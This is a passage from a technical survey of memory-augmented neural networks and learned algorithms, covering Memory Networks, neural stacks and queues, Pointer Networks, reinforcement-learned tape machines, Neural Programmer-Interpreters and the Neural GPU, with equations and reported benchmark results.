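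The gap in accuracy between database and text comes partly from how the facts are worded. When Miller and colleagues rewrote the database entries as simple sentences, using one fixed phrase for each kind of fact, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 82.9%, although the sentences contained all the same facts. Joining facts into longer sentences and replacing film titles with "it" lowered accuracy to 72.5%.

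Separate keys and values helped even more on WikiQA, where the task is to choose the Wikipedia sentence that best answers a question. The Key-Value Memory Network scored 0.707 in mean average precision, which measures how near the top the right sentences rank. An ordinary Memory Network scored 0.517, and the best competing model, which had no such memory, scored 0.706.

### Dynamic Memory Networks

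*Ask Me Anything* (Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues, 2015) introduced Dynamic Memory Networks, which make their hops with a recurrent network. One GRU reads the whole story and keeps its state at the end of each sentence as a fact. On each pass over the facts, the model gives every fact a gate between 0 and 1, based on the question and the result of the previous pass. A second GRU then reads the facts in order and largely skips those with gates near 0, so the result can depend on their order, unlike a weighted average. With labelled supporting facts, the model reached 93.6% on bAbI, against 93.3% for the extended Memory Network. On questions with three supporting facts, it got 16.7% right with up to two passes and 95.2% with up to five. The original design depended heavily on the labels. Without them, its mean error was 11.8% even with 10,000 training questions per task. Xiong, Merity and Socher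 (2016) reduced this to 2.8% in *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, mainly by letting information pass between sentences in both directions before the first pass over the facts. But their version still got 45.3% of the basic induction questions wrong, while a simpler End-to-End Memory Network that only adds each read to the query got 0.4% wrong. They suggested that the more complex update may keep the model from learning some simple tasks.

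## Stacks, pointers and discrete memory access, 2015 to 2016

Memory Networks and Neural Turing Machines can access any memory slot at any time. In 2015 several groups tried memories with stricter rules, where a network can only use the top of a stack, move a read head by one cell, or choose among the items of its own input. Stricter rules leave the network less to learn. For example, to reverse a list on a stack, it only has to learn when to push and when to pop, because a stack returns items in reverse order. But a single stack cannot return a list in its original order, so the same rule makes copying harder. Most experiments of this period show some form of this tradeoff.

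### A stack made of averages

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, presented their design as a follow-up to work from the early 1990s, which included the neural pushdown automaton. Each level of their stack holds a single number. At every step, a softmax turns the hidden state $h_t$ into three probabilities, for pushing, popping and doing nothing. Each level then becomes the average of what the three actions would have put there. For the top level, numbered 0,

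$$s_t[0] = a_{\text{push}}\, \sigma(D h_t) + a_{\text{pop}}\, s_{t-1}[1] + a_{\text{none}}\, s_{t-1}[0]$$

where $\sigma(D h_t)$ is the new number, between 0 and 1, that the network wants to store. Lower levels mix the numbers above, below and at their own position in the same way.

Suppose the stack holds 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 from the top down, and the network pushes a 1 with probability 0.9 and pops with probability 0.1. The new top is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The old top moves down one level and becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, whereas an exact push would have kept it at 0.8. These errors add up over a long sequence.

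A network can have several stacks, which influence each other through the hidden layer. In the tests on artificial patterns, Joulin and Mikolov removed the hidden layer's connections to itself, so the network had to keep everything on its stacks. It read a stream of strings with no marks between them and predicted the next symbol. In aaabbb, for example, the number of a's is unpredictable, but it determines every b after the first. The networks were trained on strings with $n$ below 20 and tested up to $n = 60$. The table shows the percentage of values of $n$ that each network got right. A network that handled only the training lengths would score about a third.

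| Pattern | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Stack network | Stack network, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 23.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^n c^n d^n$ | 13.3 | 68.3 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^{2n}$ | 23.3 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^m c^{n+m}$ | 33.3 | 100 | 43.3 | 100 |

Rounding makes the network take one definite action at each step during testing, which stops the leaking. Sun and colleagues had used a similar remedy in 1993.

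These patterns only require counting, which an LSTM can do without a stack, and Joulin and Mikolov expected a better-tuned LSTM to reach 100% on all of them. Repeating a sequence of symbols in reverse was a better test, and the stack network, unlike the LSTM, could do this for longer sequences than those in training. The stack network also learned to add binary numbers and generalised from fewer than 20 digits in total to 60, though some training runs failed. One successful network kept the two numbers on separate stacks and the carry on a third.

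Gradient descent alone was often not enough for the harder tasks, so Joulin and Mikolov trained the network repeatedly from different random starting weights. The data also had to be formatted to suit a stack, with the answers to the memorisation and addition tasks in reverse order, which they listed as a limitation.

On Penn Treebank the stack network reached a perplexity of 118, better than a plain recurrent network (129) but worse than an LSTM (115). On this task its stacks held a fading summary of recent words rather than working as last-in, first-out memory.

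### Stacks and queues with exact gradients

Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, objected that averaging across levels compresses the stored information, so the stack loses its unlimited capacity. Their neural stack leaves stored vectors unchanged and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. Pops and reads work through these strengths from the top down, as in the fractional stack of Das and colleagues. At each step the controller emits a new vector, a push strength and a pop strength.

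This stack stores vectors that the controller computes, while the earlier one stored input symbols. Grefenstette and colleagues also derived exact gradients, which the earlier work had approximated. A neural queue works the same way but pops and reads from the oldest end. A double-ended queue, or DeQue, allows pushing, popping and reading at both ends.

They attached each memory to an LSTM and compared the results with LSTMs of up to eight layers that had no such memory. The networks transformed sequences of 8 to 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 128, and the test sequences had 65 to 128 symbols. This table shows the percentage of long test sequences that each model got entirely right:

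| Task | Best LSTM alone | With stack | With queue | With DeQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Swap neighbouring symbols | 2 | 0 | 55 | 53 |
| Move verbs to the end of artificial sentences | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add gendered articles to artificial sentences | 99 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

The first two rows show the trade-off most clearly. The stack solved reversal but failed at copying, and the queue did the opposite. The stack network still got 89% right on copying at the training lengths, probably by keeping the sequence in its LSTM controller, but this accuracy did not carry over to longer sequences. The DeQue, which is somewhat freer but still limits access to its two ends, solved both tasks, so the extra freedom did not hurt performance here.

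No model mastered the task of swapping neighbouring symbols, even on sequences of the lengths used in training. The errors came at the last two symbols. The two sentence tasks provide less evidence about memory, because the LSTM alone did almost as well. Grefenstette and colleagues thought the LSTM could exploit the short-range patterns that dominate those sentences.

At first, training depended heavily on the random starting weights. If a controller starts out popping more than it pushes, each vector disappears one step after it arrives. The stack then works like an extra hidden layer, and the controller gets no gradient from reads that should have happened much later. Setting the initial bias of the pop signal to −1 fixed the problem for every set of starting weights tested on short copying tasks.

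Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, found that a stronger controller can make a stack less useful. They trained the neural stack to reverse strings of about 10 symbols and tested it on strings of about 20, repeating each experiment ten times. With a memoryless linear controller, the median accuracy was 100%, though the worst run reached only 49%. With an LSTM controller, which relied on its own state, the median was 71%, hardly better than the 69% of an LSTM with no stack. When predicting closing brackets, even the linear controller used the top of the stack as ordinary storage and never popped it. Hao and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours these approximate solutions because few training examples need the stack.

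### Attention weights as the answer

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) changed the network's output instead of its memory. In many problems, the answer is made up of items from the input. For example, one can describe the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex polygon that contains them all, by listing the points at its corners. An ordinary network has one output for each word in a fixed vocabulary, so a network built for 50 points cannot handle 51.

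A Pointer Network scores each input item $j$ against the decoder's state $s_i$ in the same way as the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, and applies a softmax:

$$e_{ij} = v \cdot \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 s_i), \qquad P(\text{output } i \text{ is item } j) = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The translation model would now average the annotations $h_j$ with these weights. The Pointer Network instead outputs the weights as probabilities over the input points, so with 500 points it has 500 probabilities and needs no extra parameters. It then feeds the chosen point into the decoder and picks the next one. Vinyals and colleagues got the idea when they trained an ordinary attention model on convex hulls and noticed that its attention already pointed to the right answer.

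They trained one network on a million random sets of 5 to 50 points, with the correct hull for each. On larger sets, its results depend very much on the measure:

| Number of points | Hulls exactly right | Share of the true area covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 99.2% |

The area is a lenient measure, because missing a corner that barely sticks out hardly changes it. Vinyals and colleagues found that most mistakes involved points nearly on a straight line. The network seems to have learned a good approximate method that works at ten times the training size, but not an exact algorithm. Among networks trained and tested only on sets of 50 points, the Pointer Network got 72.6% of hulls exactly right, compared with 38.9% for an LSTM with ordinary attention and 1.9% for a plain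 LSTM.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. No fast exact method is known. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network on optimal tours of 5 to 20 cities and compared its tours on larger problems with those of three approximate algorithms. The reference in the table is the optimal tour for 20 cities and the best tour from the three algorithms for the other sizes.

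| Cities | Reference length | Pointer Network | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.83 | 3.88 | 1% |
| 25 | 4.24 | 4.30 | 1% |
| 30 | 4.60 | 4.72 | 3% |
| 40 | 5.23 | 5.91 | 13% |
| 50 | 5.79 | 7.66 | 32% |

Even the tours of 50 cities are far shorter than a random tour, which would have a length of about 26. The search that picked the final tour considered only valid ones. Without this restriction, the network produced no valid tour for at least 10% of problems with more than 20 cities, because it skipped cities or visited them twice. A network trained directly on 50 cities averaged a shorter 6.09, so much of the excess length at 50 comes from the change in the number of cities between training and testing. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that the network extrapolated further on convex hulls because those are much easier to compute.

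"Pointer Networks" also reports results on Delaunay triangulation, which joins points into triangles so that the circle through the corners of each triangle contains no other point. The network got 80.7% of triangulations right with 5 points, 22.6% with 10 and none with 50.

Later versions extrapolated much further. In *Combinatorial Optimization by Graph Pointer Networks and Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Ge and colleagues (2019) added a layer that represents the relationships between cities and trained the network by reinforcement learning instead of on solved examples. Networks trained on 50 or 100 cities generalised well to 500 and 1,000.

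A Pointer Network can only output items from its input, so it cannot produce a new value such as the sum of two numbers. It also has no table to write intermediate results to. However, it only has to learn which item to choose, not how to reproduce it.

### Why hard access requires sampling

A Pointer Network picks a single item at each step, but it is easy to train because each example shows which item should come next. Training examples usually don't show where a network should read in its memory. A soft read can be trained without that label because the gradient corrects the weight of every slot. A hard read blocks this gradient, so the only way to learn the effect of reading a different slot is to try it.

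Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, took this approach. They wanted networks to use outside tools such as search engines, which accept only discrete actions and provide no gradient. Hard access also keeps the computation needed to read a cell constant, however long the tape is. Their model has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. The input and memory heads can move one cell left, stay or move one cell right, while the output head can stay or move forward.

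Let $a$ be a complete sequence of moves, $p(a)$ the probability that the network makes it, and $R(a)$ the total reward, which is higher when the network gives the correct symbols a higher probability. Training should maximise the average reward $J$:

$$J = \sum_a p(a)\,R(a), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_a p(a)\,\nabla \log p(a)\,R(a)$$

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The second formula uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. It treats the reward as a plain number, so the probabilities, which come from a softmax, must be differentiable, but the effect of a move on the tape need not be.

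With 18 combinations of moves at each step, there are about $10^{25}$ sequences of 20 steps, far too many to add up. But each term in the second sum has the factor $p(a)$, so the sum is an average, and training can estimate it by sampling sequences of moves from the network's probabilities. This is the REINFORCE rule. Ordinary backpropagation still trains what the network writes to its memory and its output.

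These estimates are noisy. Suppose a head moves right or left with equal probability, and the reward is 10 for right and 9 for left. If a single number controls the choice through a logistic sigmoid, the true gradient is 0.25, but each sample gives either +5 or −4.5. The samples average to the true gradient, but half of them have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5, the average reward, from each reward makes both samples exactly 0.25.

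Zaremba and Sutskever needed baselines of this kind, including a separate LSTM that read the whole input in advance to predict how hard the example was. They also credited each move only with the rewards that came after it. The noise made their program hard to check, because comparing its gradient with the true one by sampling would have taken billions of samples even on a tiny problem. They instead wrote a test that runs through every possible sequence of moves once. Early versions of the program contained errors.

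Even so, training either succeeded within 20,000 updates or failed completely. Without a curriculum of gradually longer examples, the network solved only sequences of about five symbols. An LSTM controller learned to copy a sequence and to remove repeated symbols, but failed to reverse a sequence or copy it several times. A controller with built-in connections for passing a symbol straight from the input to the memory or output solved all five tasks. Zaremba and Sutskever regarded these connections as a drawback because they help only with rearranging symbols. Only one of the five tasks, reversing a list that the network could read just once from left to right, required the memory tape, so there is little evidence that the model could learn to use a writable memory. Sorting and long addition were too difficult.

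Gulcehre and colleagues combined soft and hard access in one version of the NTM. For hard access, the model chose slots at random according to the softmax weights during training, and afterwards took the slot with the highest weight. With a GRU controller, hard access beat soft access on the bAbI questions. With a feedforward controller, training was more difficult, so they began with soft access and gradually switched to hard. *Hierarchical Memory Networks* (2016) suggests a compromise for very large memories, in which a fast search picks out a subset of the slots and the model does a soft read over only those.

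### Read heads that move

In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) simplified the problem by removing the writable memory. The input lies on a tape or a two-dimensional grid, and the network moves a read head over it one cell at a time. To add two long numbers, for example, it has to read the digits in each column, then move to the next column while remembering the carry.

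The network was trained with Q-learning, in which it estimates the total future reward for each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It earned 1 for every correct digit, and the attempt ended at the first mistake. Standard Q-learning failed on most tasks, so a modified version divided each estimate by the number of digits still to come, which keeps the values in the same range for short and long inputs. It also updated the estimates using the actual rewards over many steps instead of one, and penalised high estimates for wrong actions.

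The table shows the percentage of ten training runs that succeeded, meaning that the network answered 50 test problems without any error:

| Task | Standard method, 100 digits | With all changes, 100 digits | With all changes, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse (feedforward controller) | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Add two numbers | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Add three numbers (special curriculum) | 80 | 80 | 60 |
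| Multiply by one digit | 0 | 100 | 0 |

No single controller solved every task. A feedforward controller could reverse a list, but it has no state, so it could not carry a digit when adding. A GRU controller could add, but none of its runs learned to reverse. To reverse a list, the head has to move right until it reaches the end marker and then move left, but the extra memory allowed the controller to learn to time the turn by the number of steps instead. In Zaremba and colleagues' experiments, LSTM controllers trained on lists of up to ten symbols learned to turn after about ten steps and became unsure on longer lists.

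Larger controllers also did worse. On copying, 90% of runs succeeded with 200 units, but only 30% with 600. Reinforcement learning was probably not the cause, since accuracy on long inputs fell in much the same way when training included the correct moves. As with the memory, the controller needs enough state to handle the task, but too much lets the network learn the training length instead of the procedure.

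### Registers and trees

Neural Random-Access Machines (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) return to soft access but let the network store addresses. Each register and memory cell holds a probability distribution over whole numbers, which can also serve as a pointer to another cell. At each step, the controller connects 14 fixed operations, such as reading, writing, adding and comparing, into a small circuit. The model cannot search memory by content. After training on lists of up to 15 items, it copied, reversed and incremented lists of 50 without error, but it generalised poorly when merging sorted lists or searching a linked list, where each item contains the address of the next. On the harder tasks, only about 11% of random starting points led to a perfect solution even with the best settings, and about 1% did without random noise added to the gradients. *Adding Gradient Noise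 Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) also reports more than ten times as many successes with noise, across 100 starting points.

Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016), in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, arranged the slots as the leaves of a binary tree, where each inner node holds a learned summary of the two nodes below it. To reach a slot, the network starts at the top and chooses left or right at each node, so reaching one of 1,024 slots takes ten choices, whereas ordinary attention would compute 1,024 scores. The network learns these choices with REINFORCE. After training on up to 32 items, it merged sorted lists of 65 to 128 items with an error in 2.5% of outputs, while an LSTM with ordinary attention got every output wrong. The tree-based network also sorted well at these lengths, but it did not generalise on addition. Andrychowicz and Kurach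 thought the tree suited tasks that work on ranges of neighbouring slots, and that an NTM would find it easier to look up an item by its content. A soft version, which averages over all the leaves, was slightly easier to train but generalised less well to larger trees and lost the gain in speed. Later work still follows a single path through a tree. For example, *Phasor Memory Networks* (2026) picks one branch at each level.

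## Learning to run programs, 2014 to 2017

Stacks, tapes and trees give a network somewhere to store data. Some of the same researchers also worked on the computation itself, training networks to predict a program's printed output, to call stored subroutines, or to repeatedly apply one small update to a whole grid of numbers until the grid held the answer. As with the memory designs, they found that a network can score very well on a test without having learned the procedure.

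### Reading Python one character at a time

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a two-layer LSTM with no external memory to read short Python programs and output what they print. The paper appeared in October 2014, the same month as the Neural Turing Machine. In a typical program, a variable starts at 8584, a loop adds 920 to it eight times, and two further lines add 1500 and 7567, giving 25011. The network read the program as a string of characters and produced the answer one digit at a time. It was never told that + means addition or that 7 comes after 6.

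Zaremba and Sutskever's programs could contain addition, subtraction, multiplication, variables, if-statements and loops. An LSTM reads its input once and has a state of fixed size, so they allowed only programs that one pass with constant memory can evaluate. They ruled out nested loops and kept one factor in every multiplication small.

The difficulty depended on how many digits the numbers had and how many operations each program combined. Training on hard programs from the start worked poorly. The obvious curriculum, which started with one-digit numbers and moved up a level when progress stopped, sometimes gave even worse results. The best method mixed examples from the current level of this curriculum with examples drawn at random from all levels.

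Zaremba and Sutskever suspected that the simple curriculum failed because a network trained only on five-digit numbers learns to spread the digits over its whole hidden state. Nothing in its training rewards leaving part of the state free, so it has to rearrange everything to store a sixth digit. They thought that including a few harder examples from the start would prevent this. They did not test the explanation directly, but later researchers adopted the mixed curriculum.

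With this curriculum, the LSTM added two nine-digit numbers with 99% per-character accuracy. The network received the correct earlier digits when it predicted each new one. An answer has about eleven characters, including the end mark, so if the errors were independent, about 90% of complete answers would be right.

The errors on whole programs are more revealing. These are some of the predictions of the network trained with the best curriculum, again with the correct earlier digits supplied:

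| What the program prints | Correct answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4849 | 4849 | 4849 |
| 267900, after an if-statement rejects 17 × 711621 | 267900 | 267900 |
| 5997 − 738 | 5259 | 5229 |
| 16 × 3071 | 49136 | 49626 |
| 1079 plus ten times 4729 | 48369 | 48009 |
| 8 × 786463 | 6291704 | 6270004 |

The network could copy a number and choose the right branch of an if-statement. In arithmetic, it got the first digits and the last digit right but the middle digits wrong. The first digits require only a rough estimate of the result, and the last digit depends only on the last digits of the inputs, but the middle digits require exact carrying.

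Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged that a network could score well by adding digits column by column and ignoring carries, or by memorising all sums of two-digit numbers. They did not know how much their LSTM relied on such shortcuts, because the test programs came from the same distribution as the training programs.

### Programs that call other programs

An LSTM that reads a program must work out every operation in its hidden state. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) of Reed and de Freitas divides the work among small programs that call one another, and writes intermediate results to a scratch pad. Language models later began writing out their intermediate steps as text.

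Each program in an NPI is a learned vector. A program memory stores these vectors, each with its own key, and a single LSTM, the core, runs all of them. At each step, an encoder turns the part of the scratch pad that the network can see, together with any arguments from the calling program, into a vector $s_t$. The core combines this with the vector $p_t$ of the current program:

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}(s_t, p_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\; k_i \cdot q_t$$

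From its hidden state $h_t$, the core produces a query $q_t$, the arguments for the next program, and the probability that the current program has finished. The program whose key $k_i$ best matches the query runs next. This selection is hard access, but every training trace records the next program, so the core can learn the choice by ordinary classification.

One of three things then happens:

- If the probability of having finished is above 0.5, the program ends and control returns to its caller.
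- If the program is ACT, it changes the scratch pad by moving a pointer or writing a digit.
- Otherwise, the network calls the chosen program. It puts the caller's hidden state and program vector on a stack, and the new program starts with a hidden state of zero.

In the addition task, the network reads only the digits under its four pointers, one for each row of the scratch pad (the two inputs, the carried digits and the result). For the sum 96 + 125, the main program, ADD, first calls ADD1, which handles a single column. ADD1 reads 6 and 5, writes a 1 in the result row and calls CARRY. CARRY moves the carry pointer one column left, writes a 1, moves the pointer back and returns. ADD1 resumes where it left off and, with no steps remaining, returns to ADD. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column left, and calls ADD1 again for the new column.

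| Column | Input digits | Carried digit | ADD1 writes | ADD1 calls CARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 and 5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tens | 9 and 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Hundreds | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | No |

Reed and de Freitas trained an NPI on 640 traces, 32 for each length from 1 to 20 digits. It made no errors on any length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. A plain LSTM that received the two numbers one after the other failed to reach 20 digits. The layout of the data explains much of that gap. An LSTM that received both digits of a column together, starting with the units, and output each digit of the sum immediately generalised to just over 2,000 digits, although it needed twice as many examples. In that layout, the network only has to remember whether to carry a one. The NPI gets the same advantage by moving its pointers, which it learned to do from the traces.

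Sorting was harder. The NPI learned bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, from 1,216 traces with lists of up to 20 numbers. It could then sort lists of up to about 60 numbers, while an LSTM failed beyond 25. On longer lists, its sweeps had the wrong number of steps, so counting seems to have been the weak point. The NPI needed very little data, however. For lists of exactly 20 numbers, eight traces were enough for almost perfect sorting, while the LSTM needed more than 250 examples.

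A single NPI learned addition, sorting and how to turn a camera to a set view of a 3D car model, along with all 21 of their subprograms. It was 97% accurate on addition, against 100% for an NPI that learned only addition. Reed and de Freitas then froze the multi-task NPI's weights and taught it to find the largest number in a list by training only two new program vectors. The new program calls bubble sort and then moves the pointers to the right-hand end. The network solved the new task perfectly without getting worse at the old ones. Graves and colleagues had hoped that a Neural Turing Machine could reuse a known routine in this way, though the NPI again needed traces to learn when to call the routine.

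As the library grows, an old program might call a new one by mistake. Reed and de Freitas suggested either continuing to train on traces of the old programs or barring old programs from calling newer ones. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (2018) points out that the core has to choose among all the learned programs at every step.

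### What recursion made provable

In the original traces, ADD calls ADD1 and LSHIFT in a loop until no digits remain. The hidden state of ADD lasts through the whole sum, so it can come to depend on the number of columns processed. Cai and colleagues added one line to the trace, in which ADD calls itself after ADD1 and LSHIFT. Each call starts with a fresh hidden state, so the network has no record of how long the number is. The NPI already allowed a program to call itself, so only the training data had to change.

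On addition, the recursive and original versions both handled every length up to 5,000 digits after training on 200 sums of up to three digits. When the training set contained only five one-digit sums, the recursive version could still add long numbers made up of those digit pairs, but the original version could not.

Bubble sort shows the difference more clearly. It contains three loops, and Cai and colleagues tried replacing one or all of them with recursive calls. They trained on lists of two numbers and tested on 30 random lists of each length:

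| Version | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 90 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recursion | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| One loop replaced | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All three loops replaced | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If even one loop remains, the network can still depend on the length of the input. On quicksort, which splits a list in two and sorts each part, the version without recursion learned from lists of five numbers. It correctly sorted 73% of lists of eleven numbers and no lists of 70. The recursive version sorted all the lists of both lengths correctly.

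Recursion also made it possible to prove that a trained network is correct. Let $V$ be the set of all sequences of inputs that can occur within a single call of a program, for any valid problem. Let $M(i)$ be the network's next step after the sequence $i$, and $P(i)$ the next step of the correct program. The network is correct on every problem if

$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in V$$

Recursion makes $V$ finite, because each call to ADD deals with only two neighbouring columns. Without it, $V$ is infinite, because a longer sum produces a longer sequence within the same call. Cai and colleagues wrote 20,181 addition problems that together contain every possible case, and the network produced the correct trace on all of them. Since any longer sum consists of the same cases, the network adds numbers of any length correctly. For topological sorting, which lists the points of a graph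 so that every arrow leads forward, 73 test graphs covered all the cases, and for quicksort a single list of ten numbers was enough.

This was the first such proof for a neural program, and its assumptions are fairly mild. The addition proof requires the two numbers to have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, and Cai and colleagues expected that a slightly larger test set would remove both conditions. To keep $V$ small, the verified sorting programs give the network only the result of comparing two numbers, so it does not compare them itself. The method would fail for inputs such as photographs of digits, where there are far too many cases to list.

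Cai and colleagues hoped that later networks would need less detailed traces. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small controllers on traces that record only what an expert program reads and writes and how it moves, without naming subprograms or revealing the expert's internal state. After learning from 250 decimal sums of up to three digits, the best controller made no errors on numbers of 5,000 digits. This included adding two numbers made up entirely of nines, which takes about 50 million steps, all of them correct. Another controller learned multiplication from 10,000 examples of up to five digits and was correct at 1,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues also extracted a finite table of rules from the trained controllers and proved that the rules are correct for all inputs. The proof applies to the networks themselves only if their hidden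 states keep following those rules on longer inputs, which the experiments support but do not prove.

### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained their model on inputs and correct outputs alone, without traces. They chose long multiplication, which earlier models could not do. The time it takes, at least with the usual methods, grows faster than the length of the numbers, so a recurrent network that takes one step per symbol has too few steps. They also objected that a Neural Turing Machine is slow to train, because its steps must run one after another and each one processes the whole memory to read or write a single item.

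Their Neural GPU uses the whole memory at every step as well, but it also updates every cell. It has a grid of cells, four wide and as long as the input, and each cell holds 24 numbers. The input symbols go into the first of the four lines, and the remaining cells start at zero. The network then computes a new value for every cell from the cell itself and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. This operation is a convolution:

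$$(U * s)[x, y] = \sum_{a,\, b \,\in\, \{-1, 0, 1\}} U_{ab}\; s[x+a,\, y+b]$$

Here $s[x, y]$ is the vector in one cell and each $U_{ab}$ is a matrix of learned weights. Gates like those of a GRU control how much of each cell changes:

$$s' = u \odot s + (1 - u) \odot \tanh\left(U * (r \odot s) + B\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $B$ is a vector of offsets. Two further convolutions compute the gates $u$ and $r$ from the grid, and the gates' entries lie between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its contents where $u$ is near 1, and its contents do not influence its neighbours' new values where $r$ is near 0.

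For an input of $n$ symbols, the network applies two such layers $n$ times and then reads the answer from the first line of the grid. Two 20-bit numbers and the sign between them make 41 symbols, so the network has 82 layers. For two 2,000-bit numbers, it has 8,002 layers. It has about 30,000 weights in both cases.

The design resembles a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at the same time according to one local rule. Such automata can multiply two $n$-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to $n$, so a Neural GPU has enough steps in principle. With unlimited cells, cellular automata can also carry out any computation. The Neural GPU's grid is only as long as its input. Adding blank symbols lengthens it, but *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) points out that one cannot know in advance how many a computation will need. The paper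 proves that a Neural GPU can do without the extra cells by storing more information in the numbers within each cell, an approach similar to Siegelmann and Sontag's.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. They compared it with an LSTM with attention and with the stack network of Joulin and Mikolov, which they trained only on addition. The table shows the percentage of answers with every bit correct:

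| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, 20 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add, 25 bits | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Add, 100 bits | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| Add, 2,000 bits | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply, 20 bits | 100 | | 0 |
| Multiply, 2,000 bits | 100 | | 0 |

These results come from the best of many networks. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 Neural GPUs for each task, with different random starting points and settings, and usually only a few handled 2,000 bits without error. Many more reached 40 or 200 bits. Averaging the outputs of five networks helped, and such groups almost always generalised perfectly on binary tasks.

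Training also relied on several techniques, including the mixed curriculum from *Learning to Execute*. The most important one for multiplication was starting with six separate sets of weights, used in turn from step to step, and gradually pulling them together into one. Without this, the network had trouble learning even the training examples. Dropout, which sets a random 6% to 13.5% of the numbers in the grid to zero at each step, was necessary to reach 2,000 bits. Decimal multiplication did not work at all.

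### Two times two with ninety-nine zeros

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, got decimal multiplication to work by using larger networks and training them first on binary numbers, then on base 4 and finally on base 10. A network trained this way computed more than 99% of random 100-digit products without error.

The same kind of network failed on much easier problems. It could multiply 2 by 2, but when each number had 99 leading zeros, the answer contained a run of meaningless digits. One network got 38 of the 100 products of single digits wrong when the digits had leading zeros. Which products failed varied from network to network, so averaging several networks could remove these errors.

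Averaging did not help with long carries. In a sum such as 99,999,999 + 1, a carry passes through every column. The chance that a carry travels $k$ places in random binary numbers is $2^{-k}$, so even a random 2,000-bit sum typically has no carry longer than about ten places. A network that can carry 20 places will therefore pass nearly any random test, however long the numbers are. Price and colleagues found that most networks trained on 20-bit numbers failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. In decimal, where long carries are rarer, most became unreliable after about six places. Adding examples with long carries to the training data fixed carries of 20 places but not of 30.

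One experiment trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition, differing only in their random starting points, to see whether any would learn to handle long carries. Of these, 94% got more than half the answers wrong once carries reached seven to nine places. About 5.5% could handle carries of at least 33 places, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that carries 1,000 places would take 200 million attempts.

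These failures suggest that the Neural GPU had learned a procedure that works for typical long numbers rather than the rule for carrying. It had been tested on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, but the inputs were random. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) considers the NPI's generalisation more trustworthy than the Neural GPU's because the NPI's programs build on one another. This is a fair judgement, but the NPI also received the algorithm in its training traces.

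Price and colleagues also asked whether the Neural GPU is limited by its inability to move data quickly over long distances, since information travels only one cell per layer. They briefly tried adding an attention mechanism that could shift blocks of data, but it did not improve the results. Lining up the digits of the two inputs made addition easier to learn and multiplication harder.

### Faster training

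Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, simplified the Neural GPU and trained it much faster. Their version reached 99% accuracy on 200-bit multiplication after about 800 training steps, compared with about 30,000 for the original. Each step took longer because it included examples of every length, but training still took less than 15 minutes.

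They dropped the extra width of the grid and the six sets of weights, raised the learning rate, and made two changes to the gated convolution:

- **Hard nonlinearities:** They replaced the smooth curves of the tanh and sigmoid functions with straight lines that stop at the limits. A straight line that stops has no slope beyond its limit, so a unit could get stuck there. A small penalty for coming too close to the limit prevents this.
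- **Diagonal gates:** In the original, a gate can only preserve what is already in a cell. In the new version, a third of the numbers in each cell can come unchanged from the left neighbour and another third from the right, which makes it easier to bring together data from both ends of the input.

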